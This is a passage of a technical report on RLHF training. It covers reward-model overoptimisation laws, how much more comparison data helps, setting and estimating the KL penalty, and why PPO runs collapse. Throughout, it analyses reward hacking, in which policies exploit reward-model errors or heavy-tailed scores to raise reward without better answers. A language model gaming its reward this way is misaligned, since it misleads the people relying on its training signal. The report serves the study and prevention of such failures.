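Tracing such a curve precisely would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with the 6B reward model of Ouyang and colleagues, whose score served as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always preferring the answer it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They dropped two smaller proxies because their accuracy was close to chance. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each remaining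 proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the gold reward to zero at the start. The gold reward *G* then followed

$$G(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are positive constants fitted to the data. While *d* is small, the gold reward rises. As *d* grows, so does the subtracted term, and it eventually wins. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

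$$G'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^{*} = \exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right)$$

The second derivative, −*b*/*d*, is negative, so this is a maximum. Substituting *d*\* into the law gives a peak gold reward of *b* times *d*\*. The gain falls to zero when log *d* reaches *a*/*b*, which is at *e* times *d*\*. The KL divergence at that point is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever the values of *a* and *b*.

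The table shows what the law gives for *a* = 1 and two illustrative values of *b*.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, b = 0.4 | Gold reward, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 1.63 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) | 1.12 |
| 55 | 1.48 | about 0 |
| 148 | about 0 | −3.05 |

Raising *b* from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the KL divergence at the peak from about 20 nats to about 7, but lowers the peak itself by only a quarter. The best stopping point is therefore much more sensitive to the reward model than the best result is. Someone who switched to the slightly worse reward model but still stopped at 20 nats could lose nearly a fifth of the gain available. At 55 nats, the policy with *b* = 0.4 still has most of its gain, while the policy with *b* = 0.5 has none.

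The formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues also chose it by trying various forms on their data. They have better evidence for a related formula for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. This formula gives the gold reward as *d*(*a* − *bd*), with different constants. They chose it using results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

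PPO required far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise them. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

### What reward-model size and data change

A single value of *a* fitted the PPO runs at every proxy size, while *b* fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the proxy's parameter count. Equal reductions in *b* multiply the KL divergence at the peak by larger and larger factors. With *a* = 1, reducing *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 multiplies it by 2.7, and going from 0.4 to 0.3 multiplies it by 5.3. With a small reward model, the peak therefore comes earlier and is lower. This is the best evidence that small reward models are easier to overoptimise, because it comes from PPO and covers the sizes that small-model projects use.

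Gao and colleagues argue that selection on noise affects *a*, because it makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward from the start. They attribute *b* mostly to the policy producing outputs unlike the training data, because normally distributed noise alone would never produce a peak. If they are right, larger reward models extrapolate better. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the two mechanisms separately.

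With the proxy fixed at 12 million parameters, training it on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, though *a* and *b* showed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

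Beyond the threshold, larger proxies generally learned faster from extra data, but they did not reach the threshold much sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that the second finding contradicts some of their other internal results. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters and found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8%.

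We can also use the law to estimate how much fresh labels would help. If a team replaces the reward model during training, so that each of *k* reward models covers an equal share of the distance *d*, the final gold reward rises by *bd* log *k*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, using two reward models would raise the gold reward at the old peak from 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

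The experiment's main weakness is the gold reward. One test prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 sampling picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 showed ordinary overoptimisation, picking a description of a tornado that the proxy scored much higher and the gold model much lower, at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the correct answer. Any mistake that the gold model shares with a proxy does not show up in these curves, and the two had the same architecture, so the true decline may be steeper. The results also come from one set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings, under which neither the policy's size nor a KL penalty changed the overoptimisation much.

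A recent experiment with newer models supports the finding on size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4B policy to write stories, using judge models of 0.6B to 14B parameters to choose the better of two stories. They used online DPO, which trains the policy directly on such choices, without PPO or a value model. A 32B judge supplied the gold ratings on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

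When judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, the policy's best ratings averaged 1467 with a 4B judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. Increasing the judge's size kept helping even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The trend was less regular for judges that reasoned first, and the 8B judge did better than the 14B one. The gold ratings also missed flaws here. At the top-rated point of one run, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

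### How much more data can buy

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation *s*. A given prompt makes a random share *p* of the responses suitable. The reference policy chooses among those without knowing their rewards, and an improved policy can use the results of *M* comparisons but must stay within a KL budget of *K* nats. Its average gain over the reference policy then satisfies

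$$\text{gain} \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The proof gives a separate limit for each.

For the KL budget, the proof starts from a standard inequality that ties a change in an average to the KL divergence behind it. With normally distributed rewards it becomes, for any positive number *t*,

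$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/*s*, where it equals *s*√(2*K*). High rewards are rare under the reference policy, so making them common uses up the budget quickly.

The second limit comes from the data. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* responses, of which at most 2*pM* on average suit a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about other responses, so choosing any other response gains nothing on average. Even with the exact rewards of the compared responses, a policy could do no better than pick the best of them. The largest of *N* normal draws exceeds their mean by at most *s*√(2 log *N*) on average, which gives the limit. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a policy that achieve the same growth up to a constant factor, even when the labels are noisy, so the limit cannot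 be tightened by more than a constant factor in this model.

The ceiling rises very slowly with more data because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. With *p* = 1 and a large enough KL budget, it is 4.17 standard deviations for 3,000 comparisons, 4.69 for 30,000 and 5.16 for 300,000. The first tenfold increase in data raises the ceiling by 12%, and the second raises it by 10%. If only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 17%.

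To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues had a 70B gold model label pairs of responses, then trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* could reach on 128 new prompts, with *n* up to 8,192. The square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak for the 0.6B proxies, 98.9% for the 1.7B proxies and 97.2% for the 4B proxies. For the 0.6B proxies, √*M* explained only 80.3% and *M* only 57.1%.

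The evidence for the square root in particular is weaker. Plain log *M* explained 99.0% for the 0.6B proxies, too close to the square root's figure to tell the two apart. When added noise flipped about a third of the labels, log *M* fitted those proxies slightly better. Statistical tests did favour the square root for the two larger sizes with clean labels. With either fit, the returns shrink fast. On the fitted square-root curve, two-thirds of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by the first 30,000.

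Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. The curve therefore reflects the benefit of both more comparisons and more varied prompts, and collecting more labels on the same prompts might help less. The close fit down to 600 comparisons also makes a threshold near 2,000 unlikely, and that threshold may have been specific to the older models Gao and colleagues used.

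More importantly, Aouad and colleagues did not use PPO. They used best-of-*n* and policy tilting, which reweights the reference policy's answers by their scores to approximate the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective. Both methods choose among answers that the reference policy generated. PPO changes the policy itself, so it can produce text that the reference policy would almost never generate, where the reward model is least reliable. In their theoretical model, the ceiling also applies to PPO, but PPO may end up far below it.

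It would also be a mistake to stop a PPO run when its KL divergence reaches log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, because the gold reward can keep rising well past that point. Ono and colleagues trained reward models on 116,000 to 2.3 million comparisons, which makes log *M* 12 to 15 nats, but the gold reward in their 1B runs peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats.

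## The KL penalty and why its coefficient is hard to set

If the gold reward peaks partway through a run, the KL penalty has to keep the policy from moving much past that peak. Published values of its coefficient β range from 0.001 to 0.1, partly because the effect of a given β depends on the spread of the reward model's scores, how the software estimates the KL divergence, and what the reference policy is likely to generate.

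### The ideal policy for a given β

For a single prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The probabilities of all the possible responses must add up to one, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero gives

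$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

The log-ratio must therefore equal *r*/β plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the ideal policy:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

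Substituting this back shows that any policy's objective equals β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times its KL divergence from π\*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π\* is the only policy that maximises the objective.

Under this formula, the penalty looks weaker than one might expect, because a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds by *e* to the power 1/β, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

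It also shows why a β tuned for one reward model may not suit another. Only the ratio *r*/β matters, so multiplying every reward by *k* has the same effect as dividing β by *k*. For instance, Huang and colleagues' 1B reward models gave scores that were more spread out than those from their 2.8B models. If that difference held among the answers to each prompt, the same β would restrain the policy almost a fifth less with the smaller reward model.

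Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's outputs. This helps but isn't a complete fix, because the overall variance includes differences in average reward between prompts. Those differences don't affect the ideal policy, since a constant added to the scores of all responses to one prompt cancels against *Z*(*x*). If they make up half the variance, the standard deviation among responses to the same prompt is only 0.71 after rescaling, and β acts 1.4 times as strongly as intended.

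If the scores of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the ideal policy's average score is σ²/β higher than the reference policy's, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is σ²/(2β²). With σ = 1, the divergence is 5.6 nats at β = 0.3, 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 200 nats at β = 0.05. Halving β quadruples the divergence, and so does doubling the scale of the rewards.

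The last of these figures can't be taken literally, because at β = 0.05 the average score would have to rise by 20 standard deviations, and there may be no response that scores so highly. But the calculation suggests that, at commonly used values of β, the ideal policy lies well beyond the region in which anyone has checked the reward model. If so, the policy a run produces depends on when training stops as well as on β.

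### When a bad response takes over

Suppose the responses to a prompt fall into two groups. The reference policy writes a bad kind of response with a tiny probability *p*, and the reward model mistakenly scores it Δ points above everything else. Under the ideal policy, the odds of a bad response are

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{bad})}{1-\pi^{*}(\text{bad})} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

These odds pass one to one when Δ/β equals ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which for small *p* is almost exactly ln(1/*p*). The bad response therefore takes over when β falls below

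$$\beta_{\text{threshold}} \approx \frac{\Delta}{\ln(1/p)}$$

With Δ = 5 and *p* = *e*⁻²⁰, or about one response in 485 million, the threshold is 0.25. The table shows the bad response's share under the ideal policy for this case and two others. All the numbers are invented.

| β | Δ = 5, p = e⁻²⁰ | Δ = 5, p = e⁻¹⁵ | Δ = 8, p = e⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | below 0.01% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.06% | 8% | 99% |
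| 0.3 | 3% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Threshold | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The change is abrupt. In the first case, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the bad response's share of outputs from 3% to 99%, and the KL divergence from about 0.5 nats to 20. Someone who tried only β = 0.3 would have little warning of this.

The other two columns show how smaller models could raise the threshold. A less fluent reference policy is more likely to produce the odd, broken text that a reward model might overrate. Raising *p* to *e*⁻¹⁵, about one in 3 million, lifts the threshold to 0.33. If a worse reward model also overrates the bad response by 8 points instead of 5, the threshold reaches 0.53. A β of 0.4 would be safe in the first case but too low in the third.

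A large β also limits real improvements. Suppose the reference policy produces a better kind of answer 10% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores it one point higher. The ideal policy produces it 76% of the time at β = 0.3, but only 37% at β = 0.6. With the worst pair of models in the table, any β that suppresses the bad response also loses much of this gain.

All of this describes the optimum, which PPO may not reach. PPO learns only from responses it samples, and a response with probability *e*⁻²⁰ would probably never appear in the 2 million episodes of a run by Ziegler and colleagues. PPO can reach such a response only gradually, through partial changes that each raise the score. A run with too low a β can therefore look healthy for a long time.

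Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap on a policy with only 124 million parameters. The reward was a known function, a sentiment classifier's log-odds that a text was positive. To estimate the ideal policy's reward, they sampled many continuations from the reference policy and weighted each by *e* to the power *r*/β. After 2 million episodes, PPO was still well short of the best reward possible at its KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at large divergences, because the reference policy hardly ever produces the responses that the ideal policy favours there.

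### Reward errors that β cannot contain

The threshold formula also shows when no value of β is safe. This depends on how quickly high scores become rare under the reference policy. If the probability of a lead of Δ falls roughly as *e* to the power −Δ²/2, as in a normal distribution, the threshold is 2/Δ. It shrinks as the lead grows, so the most extreme errors are the easiest to contain. If the probability falls only as 1/Δ³, the threshold is Δ/(3 ln Δ), which grows without limit, so a large enough error will overcome any β. The threshold is about 7 for a lead of 100 points and 48 for a lead of 1,000.

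Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. One way to build such a policy is to raise the total probability of responses scoring above a very high threshold *t* to *c*/*t*. The average reward then rises by about *c* or more, because a share *c*/*t* of the responses now score at least *t*. If the reference policy's probability of scoring above *t* is 1/*t*³ and *c* = 5, the KL divergence is about 0.5 nats at *t* = 100 and 0.01 nats at *t* = 10,000. With an exponential tail, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 5 nats however high *t* is.

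Such a policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high reward. This makes its average reward very high, even though its answers are no better than before. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Whether training produces one depends on the sequence of updates.

Kwa and colleagues found signs of mild tails both in their random-token test and in a more realistic one, in which a 7B reward model scored 16,000 outputs from a 7B chat model. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so worse ones may exist.

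Mild tails are also not enough if the errors depend on answer quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of middling ones. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. Yet nearly all the very highest scores belong to middling answers with large positive noise, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average quality to its starting point.

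The penalty also doesn't help when the reward is wrong, as Ziegler and colleagues found by accident. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, which trained the policy to produce text that would get low ratings but was still natural language. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon produced only that, whatever the prompt. The team were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

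### Letting a controller choose β

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target for the KL divergence and let β vary. After each batch, a controller computes the relative error, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and adjusts β:

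$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the value used for one of the paper's writing tasks, and the policy has reached 9. The relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At 6.6 nats the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. Below the target, β falls in the same way.

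The clip stops one noisy measurement from changing β much, but it also makes the controller slow. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, and going from 0.05 to 0.25 takes at least 82. β also keeps rising for as long as the KL divergence is above the target, even if the divergence is already falling. By the time the divergence reaches the target, β may be much higher than needed, which pushes the divergence below the target.

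PPO's original adaptive version doubled or halved the KL coefficient, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains an 8B model to reason about images, uses a controller that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. It targets a KL of 0.15 nats per token, smooths the measurements and keeps the coefficient β between 0.001 and 100. The paper reports faster settling and less overshoot than with a purely proportional controller, but advises retuning at other model sizes.

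Using a controller means choosing a target KL divergence instead of β. In the first case of the two-group example, a target of 6 nats would bring β to about 0.26, where a third of the responses are bad. The controller would still be working perfectly, because it measures only the size of the KL divergence, not whether it came from better answers or from exploiting the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that holding the KL divergence at a fixed value would often lead to low quality. Once a policy is exploiting large errors, it can raise its reward further by making the exploits more extreme, and the easiest way to do so without exceeding the target is to give up quality elsewhere.

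There is some evidence that the adaptive KL controller can hurt very small models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used PPO and a 6B reward model to train a 125M policy on assistant conversations. With an adaptive controller starting at β = 0.05, the reward rose, then began to fall midway through the run. Without a KL penalty, the reward settled at a higher level, but the KL divergence was much larger. They attribute the drop to the policy having moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

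That explanation fits the way the controller works, but the comparison rests on a single run of each kind. The only measure of quality was the reward model used in training, so the run without a penalty may just have exploited that model more. Zhu and colleagues also saw instability without the controller, so the controller can't be the only cause.

### Estimating the KL divergence

Computing the KL divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible response. Training code instead estimates it from the tokens that the policy sampled. Write ℓ for the log of the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and *w* for the inverse of that ratio, so that *w* = *e*^(−ℓ). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares three common estimators:

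$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = \ell + w - 1$$

The first, k1, is the log-ratio used in this report's opening worked example. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, recommends k2, which is slightly biased but much less noisy, and explains how to remove the bias while keeping the noise low.

If a vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the reference policy gives each 0.5, the true KL divergence is 0.0201 nats.

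| Estimator | If A is sampled | If B is sampled | Average | Gradient when in the loss | Gradient when in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 | 0 | 0.097 |
| k2 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.0199 | 0.097 | −0.002 |
| k3 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.0201 | 0.100 | −0.003 |

k1 is right on average, but each sample is about ten times as large as the quantity it estimates, and B gives a negative number. A negative estimate just means that the policy happened to choose tokens it likes less than the reference policy does. If every token in a ten-token answer had these probabilities, 37% of answers would have a negative total. The other two estimators are never negative and vary much less.

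Averaging over a large batch should make a negative k1 estimate disappear. If it persists, there is probably a bug, such as a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate the text and those used to score it. Suppose the generation code uses a high sampling temperature that flattens the policy's probabilities to nearly 50–50. k1 then averages about −0.02 however large the batch. The penalty now adds to the reward instead of reducing it, and PPO will train the policy to increase this bonus.

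Switching to k3 would hide this problem without solving it. According to PyTorch's documentation, if the tokens came from a different distribution, the average of k3 is still positive but no longer estimates either KL divergence.

A better way to reduce the noise is to calculate the exact divergence for the next token at each position, instead of relying on the one token that the policy sampled. The code can do this because both models already give a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Statisticians call this kind of averaging *Rao–Blackwellisation*, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes an estimator built on it. In the two-token example, it would give 0.0201 whichever token the policy sampled. Some noise remains in longer answers, because the earlier tokens are still sampled.

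### A good estimate can have a bad gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence as well as its value, and an estimator that gets the value right can still get the gradient wrong, or vice versa. The last two columns of the table show this for the gradient with respect to the log-odds of A. The correct gradient is 0.097, which is positive because making A more likely would increase the divergence, so the penalty should push the log-odds back down.

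PPO normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, where the k1 estimator gives the correct gradient on average. GRPO normally adds the penalty to the loss and differentiates it. *EMA Policy Gradient* shows that the gradient of k1 then averages zero, so k1 adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference policy. k2 gives the correct gradient. k3 gives the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the policy.

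The direction of the KL divergence makes little difference when the two policies are close (0.100 against 0.097), but it matters more once they have moved apart. If the policy has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the correct gradient gives that token a weight of ln 500, or 6.2. Using k3 in the loss gives it a weight of 1 − *w*, which can never exceed 1. The penalty is therefore much too weak on text that the reference policy would almost never write, which is the text the reward model is most likely to score too highly.

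Putting k3 in the reward is worse. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that its gradient is biased there too, and in the two-token example it has almost no effect and points slightly in the wrong direction. Someone who replaced k1 with k3 in PPO's reward to get a smoother KL curve could remove most of the penalty's restraint on the policy without noticing.

According to the same paper, every set-up it studies is biased once the policy differs from the one that generated the responses, as happens whenever PPO takes several steps on one batch. An exact correction requires multiplying the importance ratios of all the tokens in a response, and for long responses that product is extremely noisy. Implementations instead use a separate ratio for each token, or no ratio at all. Copying a value of β from another project is therefore risky unless that project's code uses the same estimator in the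 same place.

### Does the penalty help?

Experiments with the KL penalty seem to contradict each other. Bai and colleagues thought they might not need it, Gao and colleagues found that it did no more than early stopping, and Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, found it critical to stability.

| Experiment | Policy size | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
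| Bai and colleagues | 13M to 52B | 0.001 | Probably little effect for most of training |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B | Several values | No better gold reward at any given KL divergence |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B | 0.05, and a comparison of several values | Longer stable training |

Bai and colleagues' view follows from how small their KL penalty was. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 points means the higher-scoring response is preferred only 52.5% of the time. Their result shows that a tiny β has little effect, but leaves open what a larger one would have done.

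Gao and colleagues varied β with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, a run with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward than one without, but the same gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the run would have. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the other training settings. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. It seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

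Zheng and colleagues began with a plain version of PPO. The reward rose and the training losses looked normal, but people and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The answers had become longer and more predictable. They call this "pattern collapse", but because the proxy reward stayed high, it is closer to what this report calls overoptimisation. A per-token KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 kept training stable for longer and held the KL divergence near zero. Smaller coefficients gave higher rewards and let the policy move further from the reference model. Their final recipe clearly improved the answers, but it combined the penalty with several other stabilisers, so this result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

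A penalty that works like early stopping would produce both of the last two results. It would not give better answers at the same distance from the reference policy, as Gao and colleagues found, but it would keep a long run from going wrong, as Zheng and colleagues found. Such a penalty is still useful, because a run with a suitable β can continue without someone having to stop it at the right moment. But choosing that β, like choosing when to stop, requires an outside measure of quality.

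Some recent runs omit the KL penalty. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a 7B GRPO run with β = 0 in which the KL divergence rises and then fluctuates, and describes this as healthy. A good run therefore does not require a small KL divergence, though one example at 7B is limited evidence of how training would go with a weaker policy and reward model.

Three of these experiments are directly relevant to policies below 3 billion parameters. Ziegler and colleagues compared rewards across a range of KL divergences at 124M, but they trained on a known reward, so their results can't show whether a penalty protects against reward-model errors. Zhu and colleagues compared an adaptive penalty with none at 125M, using one seed and no gold reward. Gao and colleagues tried several penalties and had a gold reward to measure against, but kept both the policy and the reward model at 1.2B. None of the three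 varied β together with the size of either model, so they don't test the plausible prediction that a weaker reference policy and reward model need a larger β.

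## How a PPO run collapses during training

A run can collapse even with a sensible β. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but the advantages determine which way it moves, and their accuracy depends on the value model's predictions. When those predictions are badly wrong, one poor update can make the next one worse.

### The loop that ends a run

Suppose the policy's answers have been scoring about 2 points, and the value model has learned to predict 2 at every token. One oversized update then damages the policy, and the next batch scores 0 on average. The value model still predicts 2, so every token gets a negative advantage, even in the best answers of the batch, which score 1. The next update therefore makes all the sampled text less likely. In an infinitely large batch these effects would cancel out, but a real batch contains only a few of the possible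 answers, and the probability they lose goes to tokens that the reward model has never scored. Some of those tokens are nonsense, so the following batch contains more nonsense for the policy to train on.

The opposite error, in which the value model predicts too little reward, narrows the policy. Every sampled token gains probability, whatever its quality. Tokens sampled by chance in one batch appear more often in the next and gain probability again, until the policy writes nearly the same answer every time.

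PPO code commonly subtracts the batch's average advantage from each token's advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. The subtraction removes much of an error that all answers share. But the division makes every update about the same size, even when the batch contains little useful information. Suppose the real differences in advantage between tokens have a standard deviation of 1 and the value model's noise has one of 0.5. The real differences then account for 80% of the variance. If the policy's answers become more alike and the standard deviation of the real differences falls to 0.25, their share drops to 20%, but the update stays about as large as before.

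A high learning rate, an unlucky batch or a numerical precision fault can all start the loop. Clipping is meant to stop it early, but it limits only the relative change in each sampled token's probability. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this limit is too strict for unlikely tokens and too loose for likely ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.001 stops contributing to the gradient once it reaches 0.0012, a change that hardly affects the output. A token at 0.9 can fall to 0.72 before clipping applies, which moves 900 times as much probability.

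Small changes to the probabilities of likely tokens compound over an answer. In an extreme case, a policy that gives each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.99 produces that exact answer 60% of the time. If one batch pushes every token down to the clipping limit of 0.792, the answer's probability falls below one in 100,000. Zheng and colleagues found in their 7B experiments that the clipping range made little difference and did not stabilise training the way a KL penalty did.

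### One score for a whole answer

The reward model's score arrives only at the last token. Suppose the value model has learned nothing and predicts the same value *v* everywhere. Leaving out the KL penalty, a token with *n* more tokens after it gets the advantage

$$\hat{A} = \lambda^{n}\,(\text{score} - v)$$

Every token in the answer gets a signal of the same sign, so the update pushes the probability of good and bad phrases in the same direction. When λ is below 1, the signal also fades towards the start of the answer. The table shows how much of it is left.

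| Tokens still to come | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |

A good value model solves both problems. Its prediction rises as soon as an answer improves, so the tokens responsible get credit immediately. But at λ = 0.95, the training signal for the early tokens of a long answer comes almost entirely from the value model's predictions rather than from the score.

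It is possible to work out what prediction errors do. Let *e_t* be the value model's error just before token *t*. From the GAE formulas, the resulting error in that token's advantage is

$$-e_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}e_{t+k}$$

The error *e_t* mostly adds noise, but the errors at later positions depend on which token the policy chose, so they can systematically favour one choice over another. For example, suppose the value model overrates any answer that opens with a bulleted list by one point, and the error persists to the end of the answer. If 100 tokens follow, the token that starts the list gets an undeserved bonus of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.99 points. The actual score is then a point lower than predicted, and the last few tokens are penalised for the difference. The policy learns to start lists and to end those answers differently, although the reward model rewards neither.

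Setting λ to 1 removes this bias, but Zheng and colleagues found that it made the estimates more variable. With λ at 0, the estimates varied less but training was less numerically stable. They settled on 0.9.

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the single score for each answer is a main source of instability. If the value predictions are small compared with the score, nearly all the advantages in an answer have the same sign. The token gradients then reinforce each other, and the expected squared size of their sum grows at least in proportion to the answer's length. A few long answers can therefore dominate an update. The assumption of small value predictions fits an untrained value model best, so the argument mainly explains instability early in a run or after the value model has stopped predicting the current policy's scores well.

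One response is to divide the score among the tokens, but any such division is an estimate, and a very fine division adds more error. In PPO experiments with a 9B policy, *S2T-RLHF* reports that dividing the score token by token made early training less stable under aggressive settings, and that such methods could collapse at higher learning rates. Training was more stable when the score was divided among sentences first.

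PPO training is harder to stabilise when answers are long. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's collapse on long chains of reasoning to how the value model is optimised. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues also find that credit assignment is unstable over long reasoning. A λ that works for a fifty-token summary may therefore fail for a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens.

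### Where the value model starts

A value model initialised from the reward model has been trained to score only finished answers, so its predictions for unfinished ones can be almost arbitrary. The first advantages may therefore consist largely of differences between meaningless predictions.

A value model copied from the reward model also inherits its biases, but this is less of a problem than it sounds because the value model only needs to predict the reward model's score, whether or not that score is right. If the reward model overrates long answers, PPO needs a value model that predicts high scores for them.

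At 7B, Zheng and colleagues found that copying the value model from the SFT model, with a random output layer, led to similar final results as copying it from the reward model. The choice affected only early training. It helped to train the value model alone until its prediction loss was close to zero before updating the policy. They believe that early fluctuations occur because the value model is still changing quickly, so the policy gets no consistent direction. A smaller value model might take longer to reach near-zero loss, or never predict as well, but these experiments don't test that.

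The policy's own starting point mattered more. When Zheng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied PPO directly to the pretrained model, its language ability deteriorated severely.

### Collapse in a 3B model

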